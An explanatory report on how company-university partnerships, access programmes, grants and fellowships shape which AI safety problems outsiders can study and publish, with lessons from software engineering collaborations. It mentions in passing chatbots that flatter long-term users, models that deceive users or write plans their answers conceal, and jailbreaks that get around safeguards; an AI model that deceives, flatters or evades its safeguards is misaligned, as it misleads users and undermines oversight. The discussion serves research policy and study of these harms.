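# How joint industry-academic projects shape which AI safety problems are studied and published

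## What counts as a joint industry-academic safety project, and how common are they?

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of it concerns the model. Alignment research tries to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend, interpretability research tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings, and testing ranges from routine evaluation to deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The rest concerns how people use models and are affected by them, including criminal misuse, bias against particular groups, and changes in users' beliefs or habits after months of conversation. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts all of this as safety research, including both technical and policy work at every stage of a product's life. Other writers count only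 technical work done before release. The broad definition is more useful for identifying what the field neglects, because the narrow one would exclude topics such as the effects of chatbots on lonely teenagers.

Pre-deployment research studies a model's behaviour in training and testing, before or apart from its use by the public. Post-deployment research studies how a released system affects its users and society. A university group that puts a fixed list of test questions to an already released chatbot is still doing pre-deployment research, because no real users are involved. Strauss and colleagues distinguish the two because a model's outputs vary so much with prompt and setting. They add that a business that reaches the model through its API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) may use it without the filters that the developer builds into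 its own app.

A joint project is research in which people at an AI company and people at a university or independent nonprofit share authorship, money, data, models or staff. An AI company is a firm that develops the models under study, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An outside researcher is someone employed by a university or independent nonprofit. This definition is broad enough to cover both a doctoral student with some free credits from a company and a professor who is also a company vice-president, so an argument about one may not apply to the other.

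### Why outside researchers need companies

The most familiar shortage is compute, the processor time needed to train and run large models. Few academic institutions can now match the fixed costs of frontier research, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, an article from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute on why universities struggle to keep AI talent. Public money could in principle fix that, but it would not give academics access to the inside of a closed model. Companies keep the weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves) of many leading systems private and sell access through an interface, so outsiders see the inputs and outputs but very little of what happens in between. Interpretability work on such a model is close to impossible without the company's help.

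Usage data are even harder to get. Strauss and colleagues list what only the companies hold: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods behind fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour), and the results of internal evaluations. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, don't solve this problem, because they come without records of what the public has said to them. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare technology firms' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They conclude that critical work is nearly impossible unless a company opens systems it protects as trade secrets, and that the academics who most want to do such work must therefore expose themselves to a conflict of interest.

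Companies' reasons for partnering with universities include access to public funding, greater public trust, and an early look at potential hires, according to earlier studies cited in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025).

### The forms a joint project takes

The simplest kind of joint project is a co-authored paper. *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms*, a 2021 article by two researchers at Arizona State University and one at IBM Research, is a typical example. Each employer normally pays its own researchers and keeps the data it collected. University researchers can usually publish without their employer's approval, but company researchers may need it. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked Google documents under which the company's scientists had to consult policy and public relations teams before writing on certain topics.

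A company that sponsors a research grant usually provides only money. Amazon, for example, co-sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI with the National Science Foundation, a US public funder. The researchers who receive a grant gather their own data and write their own papers, so any influence the sponsor has comes earlier, during the selection of proposals. If a public agency co-funds the grants, the agency may make that selection.

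Company fellowships bring outside researchers much closer to the firm. OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship to run from September 2026 to February 2027, with a monthly stipend, compute, API credits and mentors from the company. Fellows get no access to internal systems, and OpenAI expects each to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week and allows about $15,000 a month for compute, so a four-month place costs roughly $125,000, excluding mentors' time. These fellows are not Anthropic employees, and they work mainly with open models and public interfaces, so the company reveals little secret information. Anthropic influences the choice of project through its mentors, who pitch ideas that fit the company's research priorities. Fellows choose among these ideas and shape the result. Over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers.

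Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) reports that such schemes are now common among the large developers. Not every place in them is for safety work. The tracks for Anthropic's January 2027 intake include machine-learning performance and reinforcement learning as well as safety, security and economics (USC Viterbi, *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, 2026).

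An access programme is a company scheme that gives chosen outside researchers credits, models, data or privileges that ordinary users lack. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives researchers credits, valid for twelve months, for models that are already public, and their universities pay for everything else. Researchers keep the model's outputs and OpenAI keeps the logs. OpenAI approves projects at the start, and applicants give their research question and planned use in the *Researcher Access Program application*. The company's usage policies still apply after approval, including to safety research, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

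In a dual appointment, one person works for both a company and a university. The Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto that gets about a third of its money from industry, has had a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia on its faculty, according to Abdalla and Abdalla. Such a person may see company data as an employee and publish as a professor, and readers cannot always tell in which role they wrote a paper. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined an article in which seventeen academics urged a high standard of evidence for AI regulation. Five of the seventeen held company positions that the article did not list, including one who was Meta's vice-president of AI research. A later note on the article acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

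In embedded assessment, the closest and rarest arrangement, outside evaluators work inside the company, on its systems, under agreed terms. Because the company holds everything they see, those terms largely determine what they can report. OpenAI offered a somewhat less close arrangement in *Early access for safety testing*, a December 2024 call inviting safety researchers to apply to test its next frontier models before release, alongside its own staff, outside testing organisations and the US and British government institutes.

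### How common joint work is

Most counts of joint projects rely on co-authorship, because papers list their authors' employers. Bosten and Kleinberg collected 58,687 papers from 2000 to 2024 in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Of these, 27.65% had at least one author from a company and 2.68% had only company authors, which leaves about 25% as joint. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found a much lower share at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, where 1,919 of 20,549 papers (9%) between 2010 and 2023 were joint. That share rose from about 2018, peaked around 2020 or 2021, and then fell. Venue accounts for some of the gap between the two studies. Even within natural language processing, the share of papers with a company author ranged from 18% at workshops to 35%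 at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences.

The largest recent count is by Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*. It covers about 127,000 papers from 2021 to 2025 in the AI category of arXiv, where computer scientists post papers before peer review. A language model sorted the papers by their authors' affiliations and e-mail addresses. In most months, 15% to 25% of papers were mixed, meaning they had at least one academic and one company author.

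A raw percentage of this kind has a defect. Bigger teams are more likely to be mixed by accident, and teams have been growing, from 4.4 authors on average in 2021 to about 5.5 in 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal therefore divide the observed share of mixed papers by the share that would arise if every team drew its members at random from the whole pool of authors. They call the result the Normalized Collaboration Index. If a fraction *p* of authors are academics and the remaining fraction *q* work for companies, a random team of *k* people is all-academic with probability *p*^*k* and all-company with probability *q*^*k*, so it is mixed with probability

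1 − *p*^*k* − *q*^*k*.

Suppose that 80% of authors are academics, the rest work at companies, and every team has two members. If authors teamed up at random, 64% of teams would be all-academic (0.8 × 0.8), 4% would be all-company (0.2 × 0.2), and the other 32% would be mixed. If only 13% of real teams are mixed, the index is the observed share divided by the expected share, 13/32, or about 0.4. With teams of five, 67% would be mixed by chance, so an observed share of 20% would give an index of 0.3. An index of 1 would mean that employers made no difference to who writes with whom.

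The real monthly values were mostly between 0.23 and 0.37. About a third of the papers had authors whose employers the model could not identify, so Maganur and Kejriwal checked fifty of these papers from each year by hand and reassigned the rest in proportion. This raised the index to between 0.33 and 0.47, and the mixed share of all papers to roughly a quarter in every year, close to the figure for language processing.

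Random mixing is a severe benchmark, however, because people tend to write with colleagues at their own institution. A similar index for any two universities would very probably fall far below 1 as well. The calculation also assumes that half of each mixed paper's authors work for companies. If most of them are academics, the true pool contains fewer company authors than assumed, chance would produce fewer mixed teams, and the index comes out too low. Maganur and Kejriwal write of a deepening divide between universities and companies, but their own series is roughly flat over five years. They have established only that joint papers are common and have multiplied about as fast as AI papers in general.

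Counting co-authored papers misses company grants, which are harder to trace. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of papers at ten leading AI conferences and found company funding in 10% of those from 2018 to 2022. They treat such figures as a lower bound because the search misses any funder that a paper doesn't acknowledge.

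Counting people instead of papers gives much higher numbers. Abdalla and Abdalla checked the web pages and CVs of 267 research faculty in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could establish whether a large technology company had ever funded the person in only 149 cases. Of those 149, 77 had received such funding, which is 52% of the known cases and 29% of all the faculty. When they added company funding during graduate school and any past employment, including internships, the count rose to 125 of 148 known cases, which is 84% of the known cases and 47% of all the faculty. The percentages were higher still for people with at least one paper on AI ethics (32 of 33 known cases), but that is a very small group. These findings cover four rich departments in 2020, and the broader count treats an internship from fifteen years earlier the same as a current grant. Casper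 and colleagues cite the study, without giving the denominator, as evidence that a large majority of academic computer scientists have had company money or jobs, but a sample of four departments is too narrow to support that claim.

A newer and stricter count covers social media research, not AI safety. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) counted only funding, employment or collaboration recent enough that a journal's rules require authors to disclose it (within three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*). Among 1,210 authors, 21% had such a tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, and 49% of their 295 papers had at least one author who did. The share is higher for papers because one author with a tie is enough to count a paper, and because the ties are concentrated, with a tenth of the authors accounting for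 79% of all the years of company support.

Even these figures are probably too low. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with public records and found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes several papers whose authors acknowledged company funding but declared no competing interests.

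None of these counts covers AI safety separately, and safety may well differ from AI at large. Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and universities in their sample. Still, if close to a quarter of AI papers are joint, and many of the remaining authors have had company funding or jobs, it matters how these ties affect the research.

Partnership may change what researchers study and what they publish. An agenda effect occurs when partnership changes the questions researchers study, rather than the answers they reach. It is easy to confuse with a selection effect, in which companies choose partners who already work on the questions the companies like. A company can restrict publication through a confidentiality agreement (NDA), which forbids a researcher to disclose what the company has told them, or through publication review, which gives the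 company the right to read a paper before release and ask for delay, cuts or withdrawal.

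## What has software engineering research learned about working with companies?

Software engineering researchers study how people design, test and maintain large programs. They need companies for much the same reason AI safety researchers do, which is that firms own many of the large systems and the records of how those systems fail. They have written about these partnerships for decades, mostly because they worry there are too few. Their accounts describe how a company and a university settle on a research question, which can't be learned from counting co-authored papers.

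*Challenges and Best Practices in Industry-Academia Collaborations in Software Engineering* (Garousi, Petersen and Ozkan, 2016) reviewed 33 papers on the subject and sorted their findings into 10 themes of challenges and 17 of best practices. The most common recommendations were to hold regular workshops with the company, win its management's support, base the research on real-world problems, show the partner explicit benefits, and find a champion, meaning an employee who believes in the project and promotes it within the company. The evidence for this advice was thin, since only 17 of the 33 papers gave the number of projects they drew on, and those averaged 4.8 projects.

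Three years later, Garousi, Pfahl and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing industry-academia collaborations in software engineering*, gathered a larger sample. They asked people who had taken part in joint projects to fill in a questionnaire for each one, and ended up with 101 projects in 21 countries, described by 64 people. The median project lasted about 15 months, over 90% led to at least one paper, and 47 dealt with software testing, the most common topic. Companies started 24 of the projects, academics started another 24, and the two sides started 52 together. (The article's abstract credits companies with starting almost half, but in the data that is the share the two sides started jointly.)

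Respondents also rated how much each of ten kinds of trouble had harmed the project, from 0 (no harm) to 4 (very great harm). A general mismatch between industry and academia, in goals, timescales and vocabulary, scored highest, but only 1.47. Lack of research relevance scored lowest, at 0.90, as one would expect when both sides had already agreed on the topic. Garousi and colleagues expected less trouble in the projects that had helped the company than in the rest, but found no significant difference. The lists of challenges therefore describe what joint work is like but do little to explain why some of it succeeds.

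### How a joint project picks its problem

*Industry-Academia Research Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) gives the fullest account of a project from start to finish. It describes Certus, a research centre that ran from 2011 to 2019 at Simula Research Laboratory, a publicly funded institute in Norway. The Norwegian Research Council, Simula and the centre's partners (five companies and two public bodies, which contributed in kind) supported it with about 21 million kroner a year. Marijan worked in one of the project teams throughout and took notes, which she and Gotlieb used to build a model with seven phases, from problem scoping to market research. Teams choose the problem mainly in the first two phases, although later phases can lead them to go back and change it.

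A collaboration begins when the company states a need. Cisco's Norwegian branch made video-conferencing systems that could run in many configurations. Its test engineers told the researchers that regression testing (rerunning old tests after each change to check that nothing has broken) took too much effort because they chose the tests largely by hand. Three Cisco engineers, two Simula scientists and a doctoral student agreed to aim to cut the cost by 20%. They then restated this target as a research problem, which was how to run fewer tests so that testing goes 20% faster and still catches as many faults.

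Most of the questions that drop out probably do so at this stage, before anyone has rejected them. According to Marijan and Gotlieb, the industrial problems at Certus were technical and arose from underperforming processes. Someone at the company has to notice such a problem, want it fixed, and be able to say how they would measure the improvement. Researchers could reasonably ask whether Cisco's video meetings change how managers treat their staff, but that question would never come up in a meeting with test engineers about test selection.

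Access to data narrows the choice further. *Industry-academia research collaboration and knowledge co-creation* (Marijan and Sen, 2022) presents 14 patterns to follow and 14 anti-patterns to avoid, drawn from 14 years of experience in three collaborations, including Certus, with 45 people interviewed and 90 observed. One pattern is to agree on questions that matter to both the business and the researchers before asking for any data, since companies want a good reason to share it. This is sensible advice for starting a project, but it also means that researchers will probably not get data for a question that has no value to the business.

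Marijan and Sen report a case in which a planned research question lost priority to a company's request. In a European manufacturing project, the partners had agreed in writing to develop a way of repairing faulty sensor readings, but Ideko, a manufacturing partner, saw no benefit in it. When the research institute SINTEF presented some earlier work on checking data against set rules, Ideko wanted that instead, and SINTEF gave it priority. SINTEF still built the repair system and demonstrated it on a public dataset, and the written plan, which came with public money, may well be the reason. Marijan and Sen defend this flexibility, arguing that solving a partner's pressing problems first earns the trust needed to work on more scientifically interesting ones later.

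Research that meets a company's stated need still requires a champion inside the company. At Cisco this was a middle manager who promoted the researchers' testing tool, TITAN, among his colleagues. Marijan and Gotlieb write that when champions left other Certus partners, joint work slowed and conversation became sparse. A respondent to the survey by Garousi and colleagues described a similar project, in which staff turnover weakened the link to the company halfway through and the research gradually lost its relevance. Champions also have limited authority, so an idea that reaches beyond their department is at a disadvantage even if they like it. In another of the surveyed projects, the team analysed the causes of defects and drew up a list of improvements, but the company could not adopt all of them because some would have changed standards across the organisation.

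The partners then fit the question to a time horizon. One respondent said companies will wait three to six months, which makes a master's thesis hard to manage and a doctorate impossible. The median of 15 months suggests that many firms will wait longer, though not as long as a doctorate takes. Marijan and Sen found it best to divide longer projects into stretches of at most three months, after which the partners re-evaluate and adjust. At each review, the partners may drop a slow question in favor of a quick one. Marijan and Sen's remedy is to let researchers pursue long-term tasks in parallel, away from the company's release schedule. That protects slow questions as long as somebody funds them, and much of the money at Certus was public.

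Finally, the company judges the result by whether it can use it. TITAN took about two person-years to reach a working prototype. The researchers had built it as an add-on to a programming environment, but Cisco needed a service that would fit into its existing test system, so the team had to rework it. One quality-assurance team at Cisco adopted the tool, and some engineers said they had learned a lot. By the standards of this literature, that was a success. The tool spread no further because regression testing was not central to that part of the business. Nobody could measure precisely how much time it had saved, since too many other things affected the length of a test run.

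Judging research by whether it is used favours questions whose answer is a tool or a technique. In the survey by Garousi and colleagues, 35 projects produced a method, 32 a tool, and only 15 an empirical study alone. An empirical study can still be useful to a company, but its usefulness is harder to show afterwards. Partners can also leave when they stop seeing a use for the work. The Norwegian customs service and the engineering firm FMC Technologies left Certus partway through, when their strategies no longer matched its goals.

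### The dispute over relevance

Many software engineers would say this filter is good for the field. Lionel Briand, who led a software testing laboratory in Luxembourg and was briefly a member of Certus, has argued since 2012 that academic research has little effect on practice because too little of it addresses real engineering problems and because universities reward publication counts. He recommends "context-driven research", in which the researcher defines the problem with a partner in a particular domain and looks for a solution that works under that domain's constraints instead of a universal one. Marijan and Gotlieb made this a pillar of their model.

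A good deal of evidence supports Briand. Arcuri (2019), in *An Experience Report On Applying Software Testing Academic Results In Industry*, lists testing topics that never came up in his daily work at companies, although they had hundreds or even thousands of academic papers and his systems were in theory natural cases for them. Garousi and Felderer compared what industry and academics focus on in software testing, and called their 2017 article "Worlds apart". In the same year, Ivanov and colleagues surveyed software engineers and compared their answers with the papers at two leading conferences. *Impact of Software Engineering Research in Practice* (2022) reports that the engineers cared more about productivity than about quality, while most of the papers dealt with verification and validation, that is, checking that software does what it should.

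Practitioners are more positive about individual papers. For *How Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Software Engineering Research*, Lo, Nagappan and Zimmermann (2015) invited 3,000 people at Microsoft to rate the ideas in 571 conference papers as essential, worthwhile, unimportant or unwise. The 512 who took part gave 17,913 ratings, about 31 per paper, and were positive on the whole. A paper's score was unrelated to its citation count. Carver, Dieste and colleagues (2016) did the same with papers from a conference on empirical software engineering in *How practitioners perceive the relevance of ESEM research*, and practitioners again found the work generally relevant. Researchers may also be working more closely with companies. *A Survey on Web Testing* (2025) covers 24 articles with experiments on industrial systems, whereas an earlier survey of the same area found only six that involved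 applications from industry.

These results are easier to reconcile than the tone of the debate suggests, because an engineer can think most papers worthwhile and still wish that the field as a whole spent its effort differently. The Microsoft study also has obvious limits, since it covers a single employer, five in six of those invited did not take part, and calling an idea worthwhile commits a respondent to nothing. One argument against Briand is that research reaches practice slowly. Marijan and Gotlieb report that a project of the ACM, the main professional society for computing, found that this can take 15 to 20 years in software engineering. If so, a company's needs this year are a poor guide to what it will eventually use. *How do Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Requirements Engineering Research?* (2020) treats the matter as still open, and Garousi (2020) observes that similar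 concerns exist in every area of science.

Of these findings, the one by Ivanov and colleagues reveals the most about agenda effects. If academics had followed the engineers' stated priorities, they would presumably have moved effort from catching faults to speeding up development. Faults matter a great deal to software users, but these surveys covered only developers. "Relevance" in this debate means relevance to practitioners, and neither side has tried to measure any other kind.

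### Confidentiality and publishing

In the survey by Garousi and colleagues, problems with contracts, privacy and intellectual property scored 1.13 out of 4, around the middle of the ten types of problems. In a few cases, though, they were severe. One project ended only because two graduate students could not get security clearance. One respondent wrote that confidentiality constraints and lawyers were "by far the most harmful problems", and another complained that some Swedish universities refuse to sign confidentiality agreements, which prevents collaboration.

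More often, researchers publish the paper but have to leave something out. One respondent had to omit specific measurements that would have strengthened the argument. Another had "rich findings" from a company but could discuss the subject publicly only through smaller, open-source examples. In a third case, even naming the company in a paper was difficult. Projects like these can still count towards the 90% that led to a publication, so that figure is a poor measure of how much of the researchers' findings reached other people.

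According to Marijan and Sen, companies worry about exposing trade secrets and flaws in their systems, and some have a strict internal process for vetting papers, which can discourage everyone involved from doing a thorough study. At Certus, the agreement between the partners allowed Simula to publish after it had scrutinised the results with the companies. Marijan and Gotlieb consider it good practice for the joint team, sometimes with higher management, to ask before publication whether a partner wants to protect anything. Neither account gives the number of papers that a partner delayed or changed, so it is impossible to tell whether these checks are a courtesy or a serious restriction.

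Pressure to report good results can also come from public funders. Marijan and Sen describe publicly funded projects in which the lead partner has to keep the research council happy, and so reports "a steady streak of positiveness" while glossing over poor outcomes and partners who have stopped taking part. They want funders to give negative results as much weight as positive ones. Companies also have a reason to welcome favourable papers. Marijan and Sen report that articles on how Cisco tested its video systems increased trust in the products.

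### How far these studies can be trusted

Nearly everything above rests on the opinions of people who took part. Garousi and colleagues supplied 46 of the 101 projects in their 2019 survey from their own work. Their first round of about 100 invitations brought in 11 descriptions from other people, and a second round of about 150, with personal reminders, brought in 49. The article puts the share of projects that helped the company at 61% in the abstract, and at 68% and 76% in different parts of the body. Garousi and colleagues acknowledge that people under-report disappointing results, so a sceptic would treat even the 61% as an upper bound.

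The two Norwegian accounts have a similar weakness. Marijan helped run the work she observed, and she and her co-authors checked their conclusions mainly by asking the other participants whether they agreed. Small discrepancies between the accounts show that such material is not fully reliable. For example, Marijan and Gotlieb report that a plan to found a company around TITAN failed because the key researchers did not want to be entrepreneurs, while Marijan and Sen, describing what appears to be the same attempt, blame a lack of resources.

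Survivorship bias is a bigger problem for this report. Garousi and colleagues did include abandoned projects, and in 20 of the 101 projects the respondents reported no effect on the company or were unsure whether there was one. But the survey covered only ideas that had become projects. One respondent mentioned 10 to 15 internal meetings before a typical deal, and an idea rejected in one of those meetings would not appear in the survey. The questionnaire had sections on the company's need, the solution, its impact and the difficulties along the way, but none on topics that one side had proposed and the other had turned down. Researchers in this field aim to make partnerships succeed, and they seldom examine what partnerships leave unstudied.

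This account of where questions drop out is therefore an inference from how projects choose their problems. The sensor-repair case supports it, but one case cannot show how often questions drop out this way. These studies also don't compare academics who have company partners with similar academics who have none, so they cannot separate an agenda effect from a selection effect. Garousi and colleagues cite one piece of evidence for selection. Banal-Estañol and colleagues modelled how academics and firms choose each other. Their model predicts that those with similar leanings towards basic or applied research tend to pair up, and its predictions held up well on 5,855 British research projects. Some of the fit between joint projects and companies' needs therefore probably exists before the projects start.

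### Where the comparison with AI safety breaks down

A software company in these studies usually wants help with its process. It already knows that its testing is slow or its documentation poor, it suffers most of the consequences itself, and a paper on the subject does it little harm, so the researcher's question matches the company's need. In AI safety, the suspected hazard is the company's own product. A researcher may want to know whether a model deceives its users or makes some of them more isolated, and much of that harm would fall on people outside the company. An AI company also has reasons to want such faults found, since a model that misbehaves in public loses it customers and damages its reputation. Those reasons are strongest for faults that are easy to notice and trace back to the model.

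Judging research by use also means something different in AI safety. A company can use a better filter or a cheaper way to test a model as easily as it could use TITAN, and the advice about champions, early prototypes and fitting in with the company's existing systems should carry over well to such work. But a company can use a finding that a product should not go on sale only by giving up revenue. The Norwegian model does not cover that case, because nobody at Certus was asking whether Cisco should stop selling video-conferencing systems.

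A software engineering researcher whom one company turns away can also try another. Arcuri stresses that there are many companies, each with its own constraints and needs. Slow regression testing, for example, is not unique to Cisco. By contrast, only a handful of companies develop the leading AI models, and a researcher studying how the public uses a particular chatbot can only partner with the company that runs it. The silenced team in the survey could write about open-source programs instead, but open models can't replace a company partner in this kind of study because they don't come with usage records.

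The closest parallel in this literature is Kongsberg Maritime, a Certus partner that made control systems for subsea equipment, where a failure could be dangerous. The company wanted to make safety analysis and certification more cost-effective, and it received a prototype tool for managing safety evidence as that evidence changes. The researchers were not studying whether the systems were safe enough. The company's need makes sense only because somebody expects certification. If nobody outside an AI company demands comparable evidence, the company has to decide for itself to collect it.

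## How do access and grants decide which questions can be asked?

Even if nobody requires an AI company to collect evidence about the harm its products do, outside researchers can try to collect it. Their progress depends on how much of the system the company lets them see and on which topics funders, often the company itself, will pay for.

### Levels of access

The table below is ordered roughly from what companies give almost anyone to what they give almost no one. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show users only a summary of that text. "Internal activity" means the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the answer.

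| Access | Questions it makes possible | Questions it leaves out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat or API | Does the model give false, biased or dangerous answers to prompts the researcher writes? | Why it does so, and what real users ask it |
| Free credits | The same questions, with more prompts and more repetitions | The same as above |
| Fine-tuning | Can a little extra training remove the safeguards or create new bad habits? | How the company's own training produced the model's behaviour |
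| Raw reasoning text | Does the model write down a plan that its answer conceals? | Whether the written reasoning is what actually produces the answer |
| Weights and internal activity | Which internal patterns go with deception, and does changing them change the answer? | Where those patterns came from, and how often they matter in real use |
| Training data | Had the model already seen the test questions? Did human raters reward a bad habit? | What the released product does to people |
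| Usage logs | What do people ask, how does the model reply, and how do both change over time? | What happens to people after they close the app |

A researcher can have one kind of access without another. Anyone who downloads an open model has its weights but no usage logs, and a company could share statistics from its logs without revealing anything about the model's internals.

Companies also differ in what they sell. Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through its own API, and it lets only a few partners test models before release. In 2024 it tried an experimental service that gave more access than the API but less than the weights. Chosen testers could strengthen or weaken some of Claude's internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts). Anthropic asked applicants how they would use the service and warned that it might be changed or discontinued at any time.

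### An example: does a chatbot flatter its long-term users?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot flatters people more after they have used it for months. With the API, she can write six months of conversations for an invented user, add a test question (such as a request for an opinion on a weak business plan), and see whether the model praises the plan more than it does without the history. This simulation differs from real use because the invented user doesn't react to the praise, and the API may lack the memory features and filters of the chatbot's app.

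Free credits let her invent more users, though perhaps fewer than she would like. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that price, a test question preceded by 200,000 tokens of old conversation costs $1.60, not counting the model's answer. Without a discount for repeated text, $1,000 would buy about 600 such questions.

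She could also recruit real people to study this kind of flattery, usually called sycophancy. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and found that models tended to agree with users more when the models had that history. Volunteers could also donate their saved conversations, which might cover many months. That is the best evidence she could get without the company's help, but people who volunteer may use chatbots differently from everyone else.

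The more technical kinds of access would help her explain how a chatbot could come to flatter its regular users, but she would still not know whether it does. She could fine-tune a model on users' approval ratings to test whether such training makes it flatter people. The reasoning text might show the model deciding to please someone, and its internal activity might show a pattern linked to flattery growing stronger as the history gets longer. The training data would show whether the company's human raters had preferred flattering answers.

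A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot flatters people more the longer they use it needs usage logs. Suppose the logs show that it flattered a group of new users in 20% of their conversations in January and the same people in 30% in June. The company may have updated the model in between, so she also checks people who joined in June and finds a rate of 27%. If the June newcomers resemble the January ones, the update accounts for 7 of the 10 points and long use for the other 3. She must count only people who were active in both months, since those who dislike flattery may have left. To test whether the chatbot's memory causes the rise, the company would have to switch memory off for a random half of users, which no one else can do.

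*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude's usage data. A Stanford laboratory asked how people divide work with Claude, an Oxford laboratory asked how they feel while using it, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked how much time coding agents save. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes these are the first public studies that outsiders have run independently on an AI company's usage data.

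The researchers never saw a conversation. They wrote a fixed list of questions, Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample, and the researchers received the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each. They could therefore ask only questions that a model can answer from a single transcript. Anthropic's own staff revise the wording of their questions over several weeks, but the outside researchers could practise only on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that leans towards casual and creative use. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations.

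The flattery question would not have fitted this pilot. Each study drew its own random sample from a short window, and the appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes longitudinal research, which follows the same people over time, as something Anthropic might support later. Anthropic also has not validated Claude's judgements of how a model behaves, and warns that the tool may describe simple agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". The nearest result is the Oxford group's early finding that Claude's warmth and users' good mood tend to occur together, but it concerns single conversations.

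Anthropic also chose the pilot's partners from among groups it had worked with and trusted to cope with a rough first attempt, and picked those with expertise it lacked. The contracts let Anthropic review the work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and information that could help people misuse Claude, and they leave the partners free to publish inconvenient findings. Anthropic says the partners pursued research it would not have thought of, though METR's proposal was similar to work Anthropic's own economists were doing. The pilot widens the range of questions outsiders can ask, but so far only for three groups, and Anthropic has not yet decided whether it can extend the scheme.

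### What the companies offer in late 2026

Most researchers have to choose from the standing programmes. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program accepts proposals on topics including alignment, fairness, misuse, economic effects and AI's impact on different groups of people. OpenAI gives each successful applicant up to $1,000 in credits and asks applicants to read its sharing and publication policy first. Once a quarter, its staff check whether proposals fit the programme's objectives and research priorities. OpenAI says the credits arrive four to six weeks after that, so anyone who just misses a review waits about four months.

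OpenAI lists slightly different topics on the application portal, including interpretability and how its models work "mechanistically". The credits are of little use for that research because API customers can't see a model's internal activity.

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program is narrower. It gives free credits for safety and alignment research, and in 2025 Anthropic said it could not extend the programme to unreleased or experimental models. According to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, the company was then receiving thousands of applications a month and evaluating them on the first Monday of each month. Staff can hardly spend long on an unusual proposal when they have so many to review.

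Anthropic offers scientists who want to use AI for their own research up to $50,000 in credits per project, according to *Expanding support for scientists*. That is fifty times OpenAI's ceiling for research on safety and social impact. Anthropic also opened 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists. The two companies' programmes serve different purposes, but a university department deciding what to do with AI will notice how much larger Anthropic's credits are.

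The fellowships give each person far more support and have a more specific agenda. OpenAI reviews the applications for its Safety Fellowship and gives priority to safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, ways of reducing harm at scale, privacy-preserving safety methods, oversight of AI agents, and severe misuse. Anthropic's mentors work on more technical topics, including supervising models more capable than their supervisors, resisting attacks, interpretability, security, and model welfare. Anthropic does not list the effect of chatbots on their users among these areas.

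More than 200 people have been Anthropic fellows since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship. The figure was 80% for earlier cohorts, but some recent fellows may not have finished. Over 35% of past fellows later joined the company full-time. This is good for a young researcher's career, but it also gives fellows a reason to choose projects the company will like. One fellow developed a quick way to block new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and Anthropic made it a key part of the protections on a released model.

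Google attaches fewer conditions to its money. In its 2025 call *AI for Privacy, Safety, and Security*, it offered up to $100,000 per project for benchmarks, studies of AI in real attacks such as scams and deepfakes, and better safeguards. A related call, *Trust, Safety, Security, and Privacy Research*, covered work in which frontier AI was not central. Google chooses recipients and amounts at its sole discretion, but the awards under both calls are unrestricted gifts, and Google tells applicants that such gifts carry no legal requirements. The plan for sharing data is only a statement of intent.

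A recipient of a corporate research gift is free to publish, but the company may no longer fund the topic when the next researcher applies. For its 2026 awards, Google asked for proposals on quantum computing. Researchers can still apply to its Gemini Academic Program for API credits and higher usage limits. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* lists evaluations and benchmarks, including ones for safety, among the areas of particular interest to the company.

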